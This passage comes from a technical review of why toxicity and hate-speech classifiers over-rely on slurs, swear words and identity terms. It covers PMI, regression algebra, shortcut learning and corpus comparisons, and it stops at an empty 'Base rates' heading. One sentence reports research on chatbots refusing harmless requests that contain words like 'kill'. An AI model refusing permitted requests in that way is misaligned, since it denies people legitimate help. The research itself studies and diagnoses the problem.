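The clearest figures on frequency and association concern words for identities, such as "gay", rather than slurs. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", so the researchers compared how often identity words occur in toxic comments and in all comments.

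In a test sample from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. With that figure, Bayes' rule turns their counts into the approximate share of comments with each word that were toxic:

| Word | Share of toxic comments that contain it | Share of all comments that contain it | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
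| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded. "Gay" and "black" are about equally common in these comments, but a comment containing "gay" is about five times as likely to be labelled toxic as one containing "black". "Queer" is a tenth as common as "black", yet comments containing it are far more likely to be labelled toxic. A word's frequency in the corpus is therefore a very poor predictor of which label it goes with.

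Dixon and colleagues say that the classifier over-generalised because words like "gay" were "so frequently used in toxic comments". They are comparing the words' frequency in toxic comments with their frequency in the whole corpus, which measures how strongly the words are associated with toxicity. Shortening this to "the word was frequent" would give a different and much weaker explanation.

### Words that nobody searched for

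A common way to find the words most closely associated with a label is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(w, \text{label}) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{label})}{P(w)}$$

The fraction is the ratio of the first two columns in the table above, so it is 6 for "gay" and slightly more than 1 for "black". A PMI of zero means the word is as common under that label as in the whole corpus.

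Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, used PMI to look for words that predict abuse in existing corpora only because of how researchers had collected the posts. Yin and Zubiaga report that "football" and "announcer", neither of which is offensive, were among the words with the highest PMI for hate speech in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. Two users had written 65% of the hate speech in that corpus, so a topic they often wrote about could easily become a predictor of hate speech.

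Classification scores on popular corpora fell a lot when Wiegand and colleagues reduced such biases. The biases were most noticeable in corpora from targeted searches, and scores fell more on corpora where a lot of the abuse contains no abusive words. Plausibly, this is because slurs and swear words can still help a model detect abuse that contains them when topic words stop helping. Keywords would then be the more dependable signal when a model is applied to a new corpus, which might partly explain why models rely on them so heavily.

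## How word counts become a shortcut inside a model

Training turns the associations between words and labels in a corpus into numbers inside a model. This is easiest to see in logistic regression, which Davidson and colleagues used for their classifier, because it gives each word a single weight. A little algebra separates the effect of a word's frequency from that of its association with the offensive label.

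### One word in a logistic regression

Suppose a word occurs in $n$ training posts, and annotators labelled $k$ of them offensive. For a post without the word, the model's estimate is the log-odds $b$, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the post is offensive to the probability that it is harmless. The word adds its weight $w$ to $b$, and the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the sum into a probability. For simplicity, assume that nothing else in these posts is informative, so $b$ is the same for all of them and stays fixed.

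Training picks the $w$ that minimises

$$-k\log\sigma(b+w) - (n-k)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(b+w)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The first two terms are large when the model gives a low probability to the labels that annotators chose. The last is a penalty on large weights, with a strength of $\lambda$, which stops the model from reading too much into a handful of posts. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

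$$n\left(\sigma(b+w) - \frac{k}{n}\right) + \lambda w = 0$$

The bracket is the difference between the model's probability for a post with the word, $\sigma(b+w)$, and the share of such posts that were actually offensive, $k/n$. The factor $n$ appears because every post with the word adds to the error. The penalty term $\lambda w$ pulls the weight towards zero and doesn't grow with the number of posts. For a rare word, the penalty dominates and $w$ stays small. For a common word, the bracket has to be close to zero, so the model's probability ends up close to $k/n$.

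Take $b = -0.708$, which corresponds to a corpus where 33% of posts are offensive, as in OLID, and $\lambda = 10$:

| Posts with the word | Offensive share | Weight | Probability from the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.38 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 1.98 | 78% |
| 1,600 | 50% | 0.69 | 49.6% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 0.00 | 33% |

In the first two rows, the word has the same association with the offensive label. With 10 posts, the word alone doesn't get a post flagged at the usual 50% threshold, but with 1,000 posts it does, so the frequency explanation is right in this sense.

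The third row adds 600 harmless uses to the second. The word is now more frequent, but a post that contains it falls just below the threshold. The word in the last row is by far the most common of the four but has no weight, because it is no more common in offensive posts than in others. Frequency strengthens any existing association but doesn't cause the error by itself.

The equation also gives the number of posts at which a word starts to trigger a flag without help from other words. At the threshold $\sigma(b+w)$ is ½ and $w$ equals $-b$, so the word needs

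$$n > \frac{-\lambda b}{k/n - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

A word needs 24 posts if 80% of the posts containing it are labeled offensive, 71 if 60% are, and 142 if 55% are. At 50% or below, no number of posts is enough. Halving the penalty $\lambda$ halves these numbers. But 24 posts is not many, so in a corpus of 14,000 tweets or more, frequency probably stops mattering much for common slurs and swear words, and nearly everything depends on the share of posts labeled offensive.

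Real posts contain other words, and their weights add up. Two words that each occur in only 10 posts, with a weight of 0.38 each, together bring a post's probability to 51%. Harmless context can lower the total in the same way, but the penalty applies to context weights too. Davidson and colleagues' model had weights for word triples, so "called me a" could have its own weight. Suppose this phrase occurs in 10 training posts, all harmless and all containing the common slur from the second row. If the slur's weight stays fixed, the phrase gets a weight of −0.65, which lowers the probability from 78% to 65%. It would take 26 such posts to bring the probability below the threshold. A frequent slur can therefore outweigh a rare context, even one that appears only in harmless posts.

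### "The Swede" in a Danish classifier

A word doesn't have to be rude to become a shortcut. Sigurbergsson and Derczynski (2019), in *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*, trained a logistic regression on 2,879 comments from Facebook and Reddit, 352 of them offensive. It wrongly flagged "quite a few" comments that contained "svensken", which means "the Swede". They attributed this to how common insults aimed at Swedes are in the training data, and concluded that the classifier relies too much on individual words and ignores context. It was still the best of the four Danish models they compared. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 100 of the 721 test comments, and that about 55 of those flagged were harmless.

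How many comments had to contain "svensken" before the word triggered a flag depends on how the classes were weighted in training. If all comments counted equally, $b$ would be about −1.97, because only 12% of them are offensive. With $\lambda = 10$, a word whose comments are offensive 80% of the time would then have to appear in 66 comments to trigger a flag, which is a lot for one word in such a small corpus. But Sigurbergsson and Derczynski gave more weight to rare classes during training, though they don't specify whether this included the logistic regression. If it did, each offensive comment counted about seven times as much as a harmless one, and $b$ was close to zero. Any word with an offensive share above 12% would then push an otherwise neutral comment over the threshold. A correction for unequal classes can therefore make word shortcuts worse, even though it helps the model find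 more offensive comments.

Their best English model, a neural network trained on OLID, had a similar problem with "she". It wrongly flagged several posts containing the word, and made this mistake less often with "he".

### One number for frequency and association

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistic that picks out words with a suspicious association. If $\hat p$ is the share of a word's posts that have a given label and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word made no difference, then

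$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For the word whose posts are labeled offensive 80% of the time, against a base rate of 33%, $z$ is about 3.2 with 10 posts and about 32 with 1,000. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the same in both cases because it ignores how many posts the estimate is based on. A ranking by PMI alone puts words that occur once at the top, so researchers who use it have to choose a minimum frequency, which isn't necessary with the z-statistic.

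A word can have a high $z$ without causing false positives. After the 600 harmless uses are added, $z$ is still about 14, but the word alone no longer gets a post flagged. Gardner and colleagues instead set $p_0$ to an equal share for each label, which is 0.5 with two labels, and this gives the same word a $z$ of exactly zero. The statistic is useful for showing that an association is real but less useful for measuring its size, which is what matters once a word is common.

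They applied the test to SNLI, a corpus for natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Because they were testing about 28,000 distinct words, they used a strict cutoff, equivalent to a $z$ of about 5. Far more words passed than a PMI analysis would suggest, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near" that are only slightly more common under one label.

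Language models had learned these weak associations. Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single words as input, and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for each label with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, the probability of the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words. On RTE, a corpus for a similar task with about a hundredth as much data, the only difference they report was 2 percentage points. They attribute the smaller difference to the smaller corpus, and the logistic regression predicts the same pattern, but they also used different models for the two corpora. Single words are very unusual inputs, so the result may not hold for whole sentences.

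More data doesn't remove an association that comes from biased collection. In Gardner and colleagues' model, a word starts out equally common under both labels, but the corpus builder has a probability $r$ of discarding any example that pairs the word with one particular label. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the other label is $1/(2-r)$ instead of ½, however large the corpus. A larger corpus makes a classifier trained on it more confident in the association.

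Models also don't always use the strong associations in their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this by editing a pattern out of a text without changing its correct label, then checking whether the model's prediction changed. In another corpus of sentence pairs, one pattern multiplied the odds of the "contradiction" label by 10, but neither BERT nor a similar model, RoBERTa, depended on it. RoBERTa also did not use three patterns that BERT relied on.

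On CivilComments, a corpus of online comments labelled for toxicity, both models depended on all ten patterns that the method had found, including derogatory language. A toxicity classifier should take derogatory language into account, so this result doesn't show that the models rely on it too much. Ravuru and Srivastava note that such an edit can't hold everything else in a comment fixed, so the measured effects are upper limits.

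### Should a single word count at all?

Gardner and colleagues use their statistic to support a more radical claim, that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. Their example is "amazing" in a film review. The word is more common in positive reviews, but they attribute this to how people happen to write reviews. A competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A model that does has learned word frequencies instead of how words combine into meaning. The argument applies even more clearly to slurs, since people regularly quote, discuss and reclaim them.

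In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that words are almost always correlated with labels, so almost everything fails the criterion. He shows this with a toy grammar that produces sentences like "the pizza turned out to be delicious". For "delicious" to carry no information about the reviewer's opinion, people would have to write that food isn't delicious exactly as often as they write that it is. Few people would call a corpus biased for failing that condition.

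Eisenstein separates two kinds of correlation by asking whether the label would change if only the word changed. Suppose reviewers in some corpus happen to like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually doesn't change the label, so a model that relies on "pizza" will fail wherever people dislike pizza. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does change the label. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by counts alone, so they need to know something about the task.

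By this test, the Danish error and the slur error are different. Changing "the Swede" to "the neighbour" would not affect whether most comments are offensive, so a model should give the word almost no weight. But a model that ignored slurs would miss real abuse, because replacing a slur with a neutral name often turns an insult into an ordinary remark. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features of this second kind are common in language tasks, and that making a model ignore them is the wrong goal.

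Eisenstein's position seems more useful for offensive language. Gardner and colleagues are right that a slur alone shouldn't determine the label, but a good classifier would still treat it as evidence, which the rest of the post can outweigh.

### Why context often loses in neural models

Logistic regression only adds up weights, so "called me a" contributes the same amount to the score when it appears next to a slur as it does in "she called me a taxi". BERT processes each word in context and can distinguish these cases, but whether it learns to use the difference depends on the training examples.

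During training, each post changes the model in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If a model has learned to assign a 95% probability of being offensive to any post with a certain slur, offensive posts containing that slur have almost no further effect. The remaining pressure to use context comes mostly from harmless posts containing the slur, and there may be few of those.

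*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures of stars and moons to show how a network can learn an unintended rule. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple network learned to classify by position instead of shape. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed. Position and shape both fit the training labels perfectly, so the images gave the network no information about which rule was intended.

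A keyword also has the advantage of being easier to detect than context. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros with two features that predicted the label. The networks could read one feature directly but had to combine several digits to get the other. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the hard one even though the easy one was less reliable. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result on other artificial data, where networks used only the simplest feature and scrambling all the others did not change their performance.

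Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured how far models deviate from the best possible use of two features in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. One feature predicted the label 90% of the time, and the other was somewhat less reliable but had a much stronger signal in the input. Linear models stayed fairly close to the optimum. Adding a single nonlinear layer produced a bias towards the stronger signal, and deeper networks had a larger bias. So the layers that let a network use context also make it more prone to overrate whatever is easy to extract. The data were artificial, but in real text a slur is likely to be the easy feature, because it is a single word with a fixed spelling, while recognising a quotation takes several words and their order.

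Frequency matters in neural networks for a reason that closely resembles the logistic regression. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data that falls into groups, for instance a large group where a shortcut works and a small one where it fails. The remaining error for a feature shrinks during training as $e^{-\eta s t}$, where $t$ is the training time, $\eta$ is the step size and $s$ is larger for features of larger groups. The network therefore learns the features of large groups first. They also keep more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, the final weight of a group's feature has the size

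$$\frac{\pi m}{V + \pi m^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the training data, $m$ is the distance of its centre from the origin and $V$ is the average variance within groups. If there were no variance, $\pi$ would cancel and the group's size would make no difference. With realistic variance, larger groups get larger weights. $V$ has the same effect here as the penalty $\lambda$ has in the logistic regression. Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks, but their data were images, so the step to words is an extrapolation.

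### Frequency and association in a fine-tuned language model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, varied the two quantities separately in a real language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In a few of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced an actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. With replacements in 0.3% of the reviews, or about 75, the model's accuracy on test reviews was:

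| Test reviews | Original actor | "Positive" actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

Inserting the wrong name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When Eshuijs and colleagues increased the share of altered reviews to 1%, the model misjudged every review with a misleading name.

They then kept the frequency at 0.1% per name, about 25 reviews, and let each name sometimes appear in the opposite class. When 80% of a name's reviews were in the matching class, a misleading name still lowered performance by 4 points. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned neural model, too, will pick up a single-word signal from very few examples, even if the association is imperfect. But an actor's name, unlike a slur, has nothing to do with the right answer, so the test is little help in judging how much influence a slur should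 have.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affected the output. A transformer such as GPT-2 contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. The model's first layer retrieved information about the name, and a few heads in the last layers passed it to the position where the model gives its answer, in a form that directly favoured one label. To check this, they ran the model on reviews with a neutral name and inserted only these internal signals from the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. The name therefore affects the label fairly directly, largely bypassing the rest of the review, much like a word's weight in a logistic regression.

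Researchers have proposed the same mechanism for chatbots that refuse harmless requests. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) attributes some refusals to verbs such as "kill", which mostly occur with harmful requests and refusals in safety training data. A model trained on this data might refuse to explain how to kill a background process on a computer.

### What a model knows before fine-tuning

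A logistic regression starts with no knowledge of any word, but BERT has already learned from general text, in a stage called pretraining, to predict missing words from their surroundings. As a result, words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar representations, and this probably applies to slurs and swear words. If so, what the model learns from a common slur during fine-tuning will partly transfer to a rare one, and a word's own count in the training corpus understates how much evidence the model has about it.

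*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises a finding by Lovering and colleagues (2021) that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model depends on how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide about it. In experiments with artificial tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that models avoided a shortcut if they had practised the relevant skill often enough in pretraining. A model pretrained on many quotations and discussions of slurs may therefore need fewer labelled examples to recognise these uses.

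Pretraining can also introduce shortcuts. *LEVI* (2024) describes a simple linear case in which a pretrained model already gives weight to a misleading feature. If that feature never varies in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning doesn't change its weight, and the model keeps relying on it. Similarly, a slur that is absent from the labelled posts could keep its associations from pretraining.

A model with good representations can still learn a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the labels in its training data. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, left DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, much like a logistic regression. They created shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways. In the first, they chose which telltale words to insert based on the label.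 In the second, a hidden third factor affected both the label and the inserted words. In the third, they inserted nothing but kept more of the texts in which a feature matched the label. A sentiment filter could create a similar shortcut by keeping fewer harmless posts with swear words.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared standard training with a method designed to discard unreliable features. For all three kinds of shortcut, standard training scored 2 to 12 percentage points higher while the shortcut worked and 7 to 58 points lower once they reversed it. A researcher who tests only on data like the training data would therefore choose the model that depends on the shortcut.

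### A few hundred counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretrained models often do better than older ones when a shortcut fails. They used MNLI, a corpus of 393,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. In most pairs where the second sentence repeats the words of the first, it also follows from the first. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this isn't true. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists. A BERT model without pretraining scored 50% on HANS, which is no better than guessing. The pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa model scored 77%.

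The pretrained models had learned from exceptions to the shortcut in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the second doesn't follow from it, less than 0.2% of the corpus. Tu and colleagues removed more and more of the pairs that contradict the shortcut, starting with those that share the most words. Scores on HANS fell, and at a cut of 6.4% most of the pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining therefore helped the models generalise from a small number of counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples to avoid the shortcut.

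The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT's overall accuracy stopped improving after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers usually fine-tune for three or four passes because that is enough for a good average score. Training may therefore end after a classifier has learned that text containing slurs is usually offensive, but before it has learned the exceptions.

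A few hundred examples are not always enough. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to recognise questions with the same meaning. That corpus has 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but mean different things, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. On a test set of such pairs, every pretrained model scored below 43%, while random guessing would score about 50%. When the researchers trained models directly on examples like those in the two test sets, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences follow a few templates, but had difficulty reaching 90% on the question pairs even with almost 12,000 examples.

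Harmless keyword uses probably differ in the same way. Reported insults often follow a pattern like "called me a ...", which a pretrained model could plausibly learn from a modest number of posts. But if a reclaimed slur has the same wording as an insult and the text doesn't reveal who wrote it, more examples won't help. The total number of counterexamples in a corpus can therefore be misleading. OLID's 583 harmless keyword uses are a much larger share of their corpus than MNLI's 727 pairs are of theirs, but they are spread over many words and several kinds of use, so a model may have seen few or no examples of a particular slur in a particular kind of context.

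## Comparing training corpora: frequency, association and rival explanations

Eshuijs and colleagues chose which reviews each name went into, so they could vary a name's frequency separately from its association with a label. Researchers can't control where slurs appear in real posts, so much of the evidence on slurs comes from comparing corpora that happen to differ. Yin and Zubiaga (2022) trained the same kind of classifier on three such corpora and counted its errors separately for tweets with and without a keyword.

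### Three corpora and one classifier

They used AbuseEval, Davidson and Founta, and gave all three the same labels: abuse, offensive but not abusive, and normal. Hate speech counted as abuse. Founta's "abusive" became "offensive", because its definition doesn't mention intent, and Founta's spam became "normal". Yin and Zubiaga then searched the tweets for the 1,830 slurs and swear words on their lists. In the table below, "harmful" covers both abusive and offensive tweets:

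| Corpus | Tweets | Keyword intensity | Harmful share with a keyword | Harmful share without a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 14,100 | 15% | 71.6% | 26.3% |
| Davidson | 24,783 | 99% | 83.7% | 22.3% |
| Founta | 99,996 | 32% | 82.7% | 8.4% |

They fine-tuned BERT on each corpus and tested it on all three, averaging the results of eight models. They also trained on pairs of corpora and tested on the one left out. These are the macro-averaged F1 scores:

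| Tested on | Trained on AbuseEval | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta | Trained on the two other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Davidson | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Founta | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

On test tweets from the training corpus, the Founta classifier flagged harmless keyword uses most often, followed by the AbuseEval classifier. The Davidson classifier did so much less often, and recognised harmless tweets about equally well with and without a keyword. All three classifiers made more errors on harmful tweets without a keyword, which they tended to label normal.

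Yin and Zubiaga conclude that keyword dependency always hurts, because it makes the classifier associate keywords more strongly with the harmful labels. Keyword intensity has mixed effects. A corpus like Davidson has almost no tweets without keywords, so a classifier can't learn much from it about harmful tweets that contain none. But if dependency is low, a high-intensity corpus also gives the classifier many harmless uses of keywords to learn from.

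On harmless uses of keywords, the classifiers trained on Davidson and Founta did best on each other's tweets, and both did better on AbuseEval than the AbuseEval classifier did on Davidson and Founta. Founta has the highest keyword dependency of the three corpora, so dependency alone would predict a worse result for its classifier. Yin and Zubiaga attribute the advantage to the wider range of keywords in Davidson and Founta.

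### Which corpus has the strongest association?

Yin and Zubiaga measured dependency with the chi-squared statistic, which compares the counts in a table with the counts expected if keywords and labels were unrelated. It is 1,831 for AbuseEval, 619 for Davidson and 57,343 for Founta. Doubling every count in a corpus doubles the statistic, so large corpora get high values partly because of their size. Cramér's V corrects for this. For a table with two rows (keyword, no keyword) and $n$ tweets, it is

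$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. The order of the corpora stays the same. But the odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tweet with a keyword is harmful by the odds for a tweet without one, puts Davidson above AbuseEval:

| Corpus | Cramér's V | Odds ratio | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | Accuracy of flagging every tweet with a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.36 | 7 | 67.1% | 73.4% |
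| Davidson | 0.16 | 18 | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Founta | 0.76 | 53 | 67.9% | 88.8% |

The reversal comes from the 220 Davidson tweets that contain no keyword. If the two harmful labels are merged, Cramér's V becomes

$$V = |p_1 - p_0|\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{r(1-r)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the harmful shares with and without a keyword, $q$ is keyword intensity and $r$ is the harmful share of the whole corpus. In Davidson $q$ is 0.991, so $q(1-q)$ is less than 0.01 and $V$ has to be small, even though $p_1$ and $p_0$ are 61 points apart. If half the tweets in each corpus had no keyword and $p_1$ and $p_0$ stayed the same, $V$ would be about 0.62 for Davidson and 0.45 for AbuseEval.

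Chance doesn't explain the reversal, since even with so few tweets the 95% confidence interval for Davidson's odds ratio is roughly 13 to 25. But the 220 tweets are a strange comparison group, because Davidson's team sampled only tweets with a Hatebase term. These tweets probably contain a term that the later word lists omit or spell differently.

Cramér's V is probably the better predictor of what a classifier will learn. The last two columns of the table show that in Founta, flagging every tweet that contains a keyword is 21 points more accurate than calling everything harmless. In AbuseEval the gain is 6 points, and in Davidson it is half a point over flagging everything. Keyword presence barely helps a classifier fit Davidson's labels, so the classifier has to use other features to reduce the remaining errors. Ranking the datasets by these gains also gives the same order as ranking them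 by the errors that Yin and Zubiaga found.

So their ranking holds up, but it doesn't separate dependency from intensity. The Davidson corpus has low dependency by this measure largely because its intensity is high, and it is the only corpus supporting the finding that intensity helps when dependency is low.

Simpler measures don't predict the errors. Davidson's classifier flagged the fewest harmless keyword uses, even though its corpus has the highest harmful share among tweets with keywords and contains fewer harmless keyword uses than Founta (3,992 against 5,517). The corpora also differ in size, topics, search methods and labelling rules, and three corpora are too few to show how much each difference contributes. Yin and Zubiaga expect size to matter little, based on earlier studies.

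### Different words under one heading

All these figures treat the 1,830 listed words as one feature, but a classifier can learn a separate association for each one. Suppose (with invented numbers that add up to Davidson's totals) that 21,000 tweets contain strong insults and 95% of them are harmful. The other 3,563 tweets with keywords contain slur homonyms such as "bird", and 17% of those are harmful. A classifier that flags every strong insult and ignores every homonym would flag only 26% of the harmless keyword uses and miss only 3% of the harmful ones. It would have learned only which words to flag, but these error rates would make it look as if it understood context.

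Davidson seems to have some of this structure. Yin and Zubiaga found that slurs about gender, which are very common in the corpus, seldom appear in its normal tweets. Slurs about nationality and class are most common in the normal tweets, and some of these may be homonyms. The Davidson classifier's good results on harmless keyword uses could therefore come mostly from words that are nearly always harmless.

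*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports that logistic regressions trained on Davidson and Founta flagged nearly every tweet containing the b-word or the n-word spelled with a final "-a", in both African American English and Standard American English. African American users typically use the "-a" spelling innocuously. So a classifier trained on the corpus with the lowest dependency treated either word as practically sufficient evidence for flagging a tweet.

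Yin and Zubiaga's test would mostly miss cases where annotators mislabelled harmless text. If they labelled a friendly use of the n-word "offensive", a classifier that flagged it would be scored as correct.

### Sampling the same source in two ways

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed one of the differences between corpora by drawing all their samples from the same source. They did this separately for 312,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and 1.8 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. From each source they drew samples of 20,000 comments, either at random or by searching for topics that attract abuse, such as "immigration" and "feminism". The random samples count as boosted because the Wikipedia collection included extra comments from users blocked for personal attacks, and the researchers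 assumed something similar for Civil Comments. They then trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier that predates BERT, on each sample.

Three native speakers had helped them cut an existing list of 551 abusive words to 151. The odds ratios and the third column below follow from their published percentages:

| Source and sampling | Non-abusive comments with a listed word | Abusive share of comments with a listed word | Odds ratio | F1 for abuse |
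|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 15% | 31% | 10 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia, by topic | 25% | 14% | 5.5 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments, random | 15% | 15% | 2.6 | 0.34 |
| Civil Comments, by topic | 21% | 16% | 2.4 | 0.29 |

Razo and Kübler concluded from the F1 scores that the data source made more difference than the sampling method. The source also made more difference to the association between listed words and abuse. In the random samples, this association was about four times as strong for Wikipedia as for Civil Comments, while topic sampling halved it in one source and hardly changed it in the other.

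Razo and Kübler couldn't attribute the drop in F1 on Wikipedia to explicit abuse, because about 65% of the abusive comments in both samples contained a listed word. But the listed words had become much more common in harmless comments, which made them weaker evidence of abuse. This change and the smaller number of abusive training comments may each explain part of the drop.

The searches used neutral topic words, so the experiment doesn't show what searching for slurs would do. It also doesn't report errors separately for comments with listed words.

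Keyword intensity also depends a great deal on the choice of word list. In the random Wikipedia sample, 15% of non-abusive comments contained a word from the list of 151. The share was 41% with the original list of 551, which includes "aloof" and "gossip", and 77% with an automatically extended list of 2,989. Yin and Zubiaga's figures might therefore be quite different with another list.

### What other explanations predict

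A false positive on a tweet with a keyword doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the keyword. Several other causes could produce the same error, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Keyword shortcut | Replacing the keyword with a neutral word removes the flag. |
| Different definitions | Errors shrink when training and test labels follow the same rules. |
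| Annotator error | Careful reviewers often agree with the classifier and not with the original label. |
| Different base rates | A classifier trained mostly on offensive posts flags too many harmless posts, with or without keywords. |
| Dialect | A classifier flags African American English more often even when the keywords are the same. |
| Missing word senses | Errors cluster on meanings that the training corpus lacks, however common the word is. |

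More than one of these can be true at once. Annotators who misread a dialect, for example, can create a keyword shortcut.

### Definitions and annotator error

Different definitions of offensive language cannot be the only cause, because Yin and Zubiaga's classifiers flagged harmless keyword uses even when the training and test tweets came from a single corpus, with the same annotators and instructions. Different definitions probably do make the problem worse across corpora.

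Large language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change the definition without retraining the model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gave models different written definitions of hate speech. Telling a model that some statements are offensive but not hateful reduced its errors on such statements. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models made the same 26 errors on HateCheck, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 involved insults or attacks that didn't target a protected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck's definition makes this sentence "non-hateful", but few people would call it harmless.

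A similar mismatch affects the most useful recent figures on keywords. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether harmless comments from three corpora were toxic. They used a smaller model to pick out comments with insults, slurs or profanity, so their "offensive terms" include words like "stupid" that a fixed keyword list might not. Their counts give these false positive rates:

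| Corpus | What annotators labelled | With an offensive term | Without one | False positives without a term, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | Hate speech | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | Offensiveness | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | 49% | 6% | 70% |

A rude comment that attacks no protected group is harmless by IsHate's labels, but GPT-4o can reasonably call it toxic, although Wang and colleagues regard the three sets of labels as conceptually aligned. This difference probably explains part of the 73%. It doesn't explain the gap in Civil Comments, where an offensive term made a false positive about nine times as likely even though the annotators and the prompt both dealt with toxicity. All eleven language models the researchers tested on Civil Comments had a higher false positive rate on comments with offensive terms.

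GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on these corpora for the test, so this kind of error can occur without a labelled training corpus. But comments with offensive terms may also be angrier or more ambiguous, so the figures can't show whether the model reacted to the terms themselves.

Some false positives come from annotators' mistakes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports 597 disagreements between a classifier and the labels of HateXplain, a corpus of hateful, offensive and normal posts. Two researchers reviewed them and judged 335 of the labels, or 56%, problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, so flagging them was correct. Other posts were labelled "hate speech" but had no clear target. The researchers reviewed only disagreements, so the error rate for the whole corpus is presumably much lower.

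Chilwant, Rizvi and Soliman (2022), in *Offensive Language Detection on Twitter*, also give examples of inconsistent labelling. In their data, "LOVE HER!! She is a BADASS!" is labelled offensive, while "She is thick though? Wtf!!" is not. Labels like these would make it hard for a classifier to learn a consistent rule about swear words. OLID's rule counts any profanity as offensive, so annotators may have mislabelled some of the tweets behind AbuseEval's 583 harmless keyword uses.

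### Base rates

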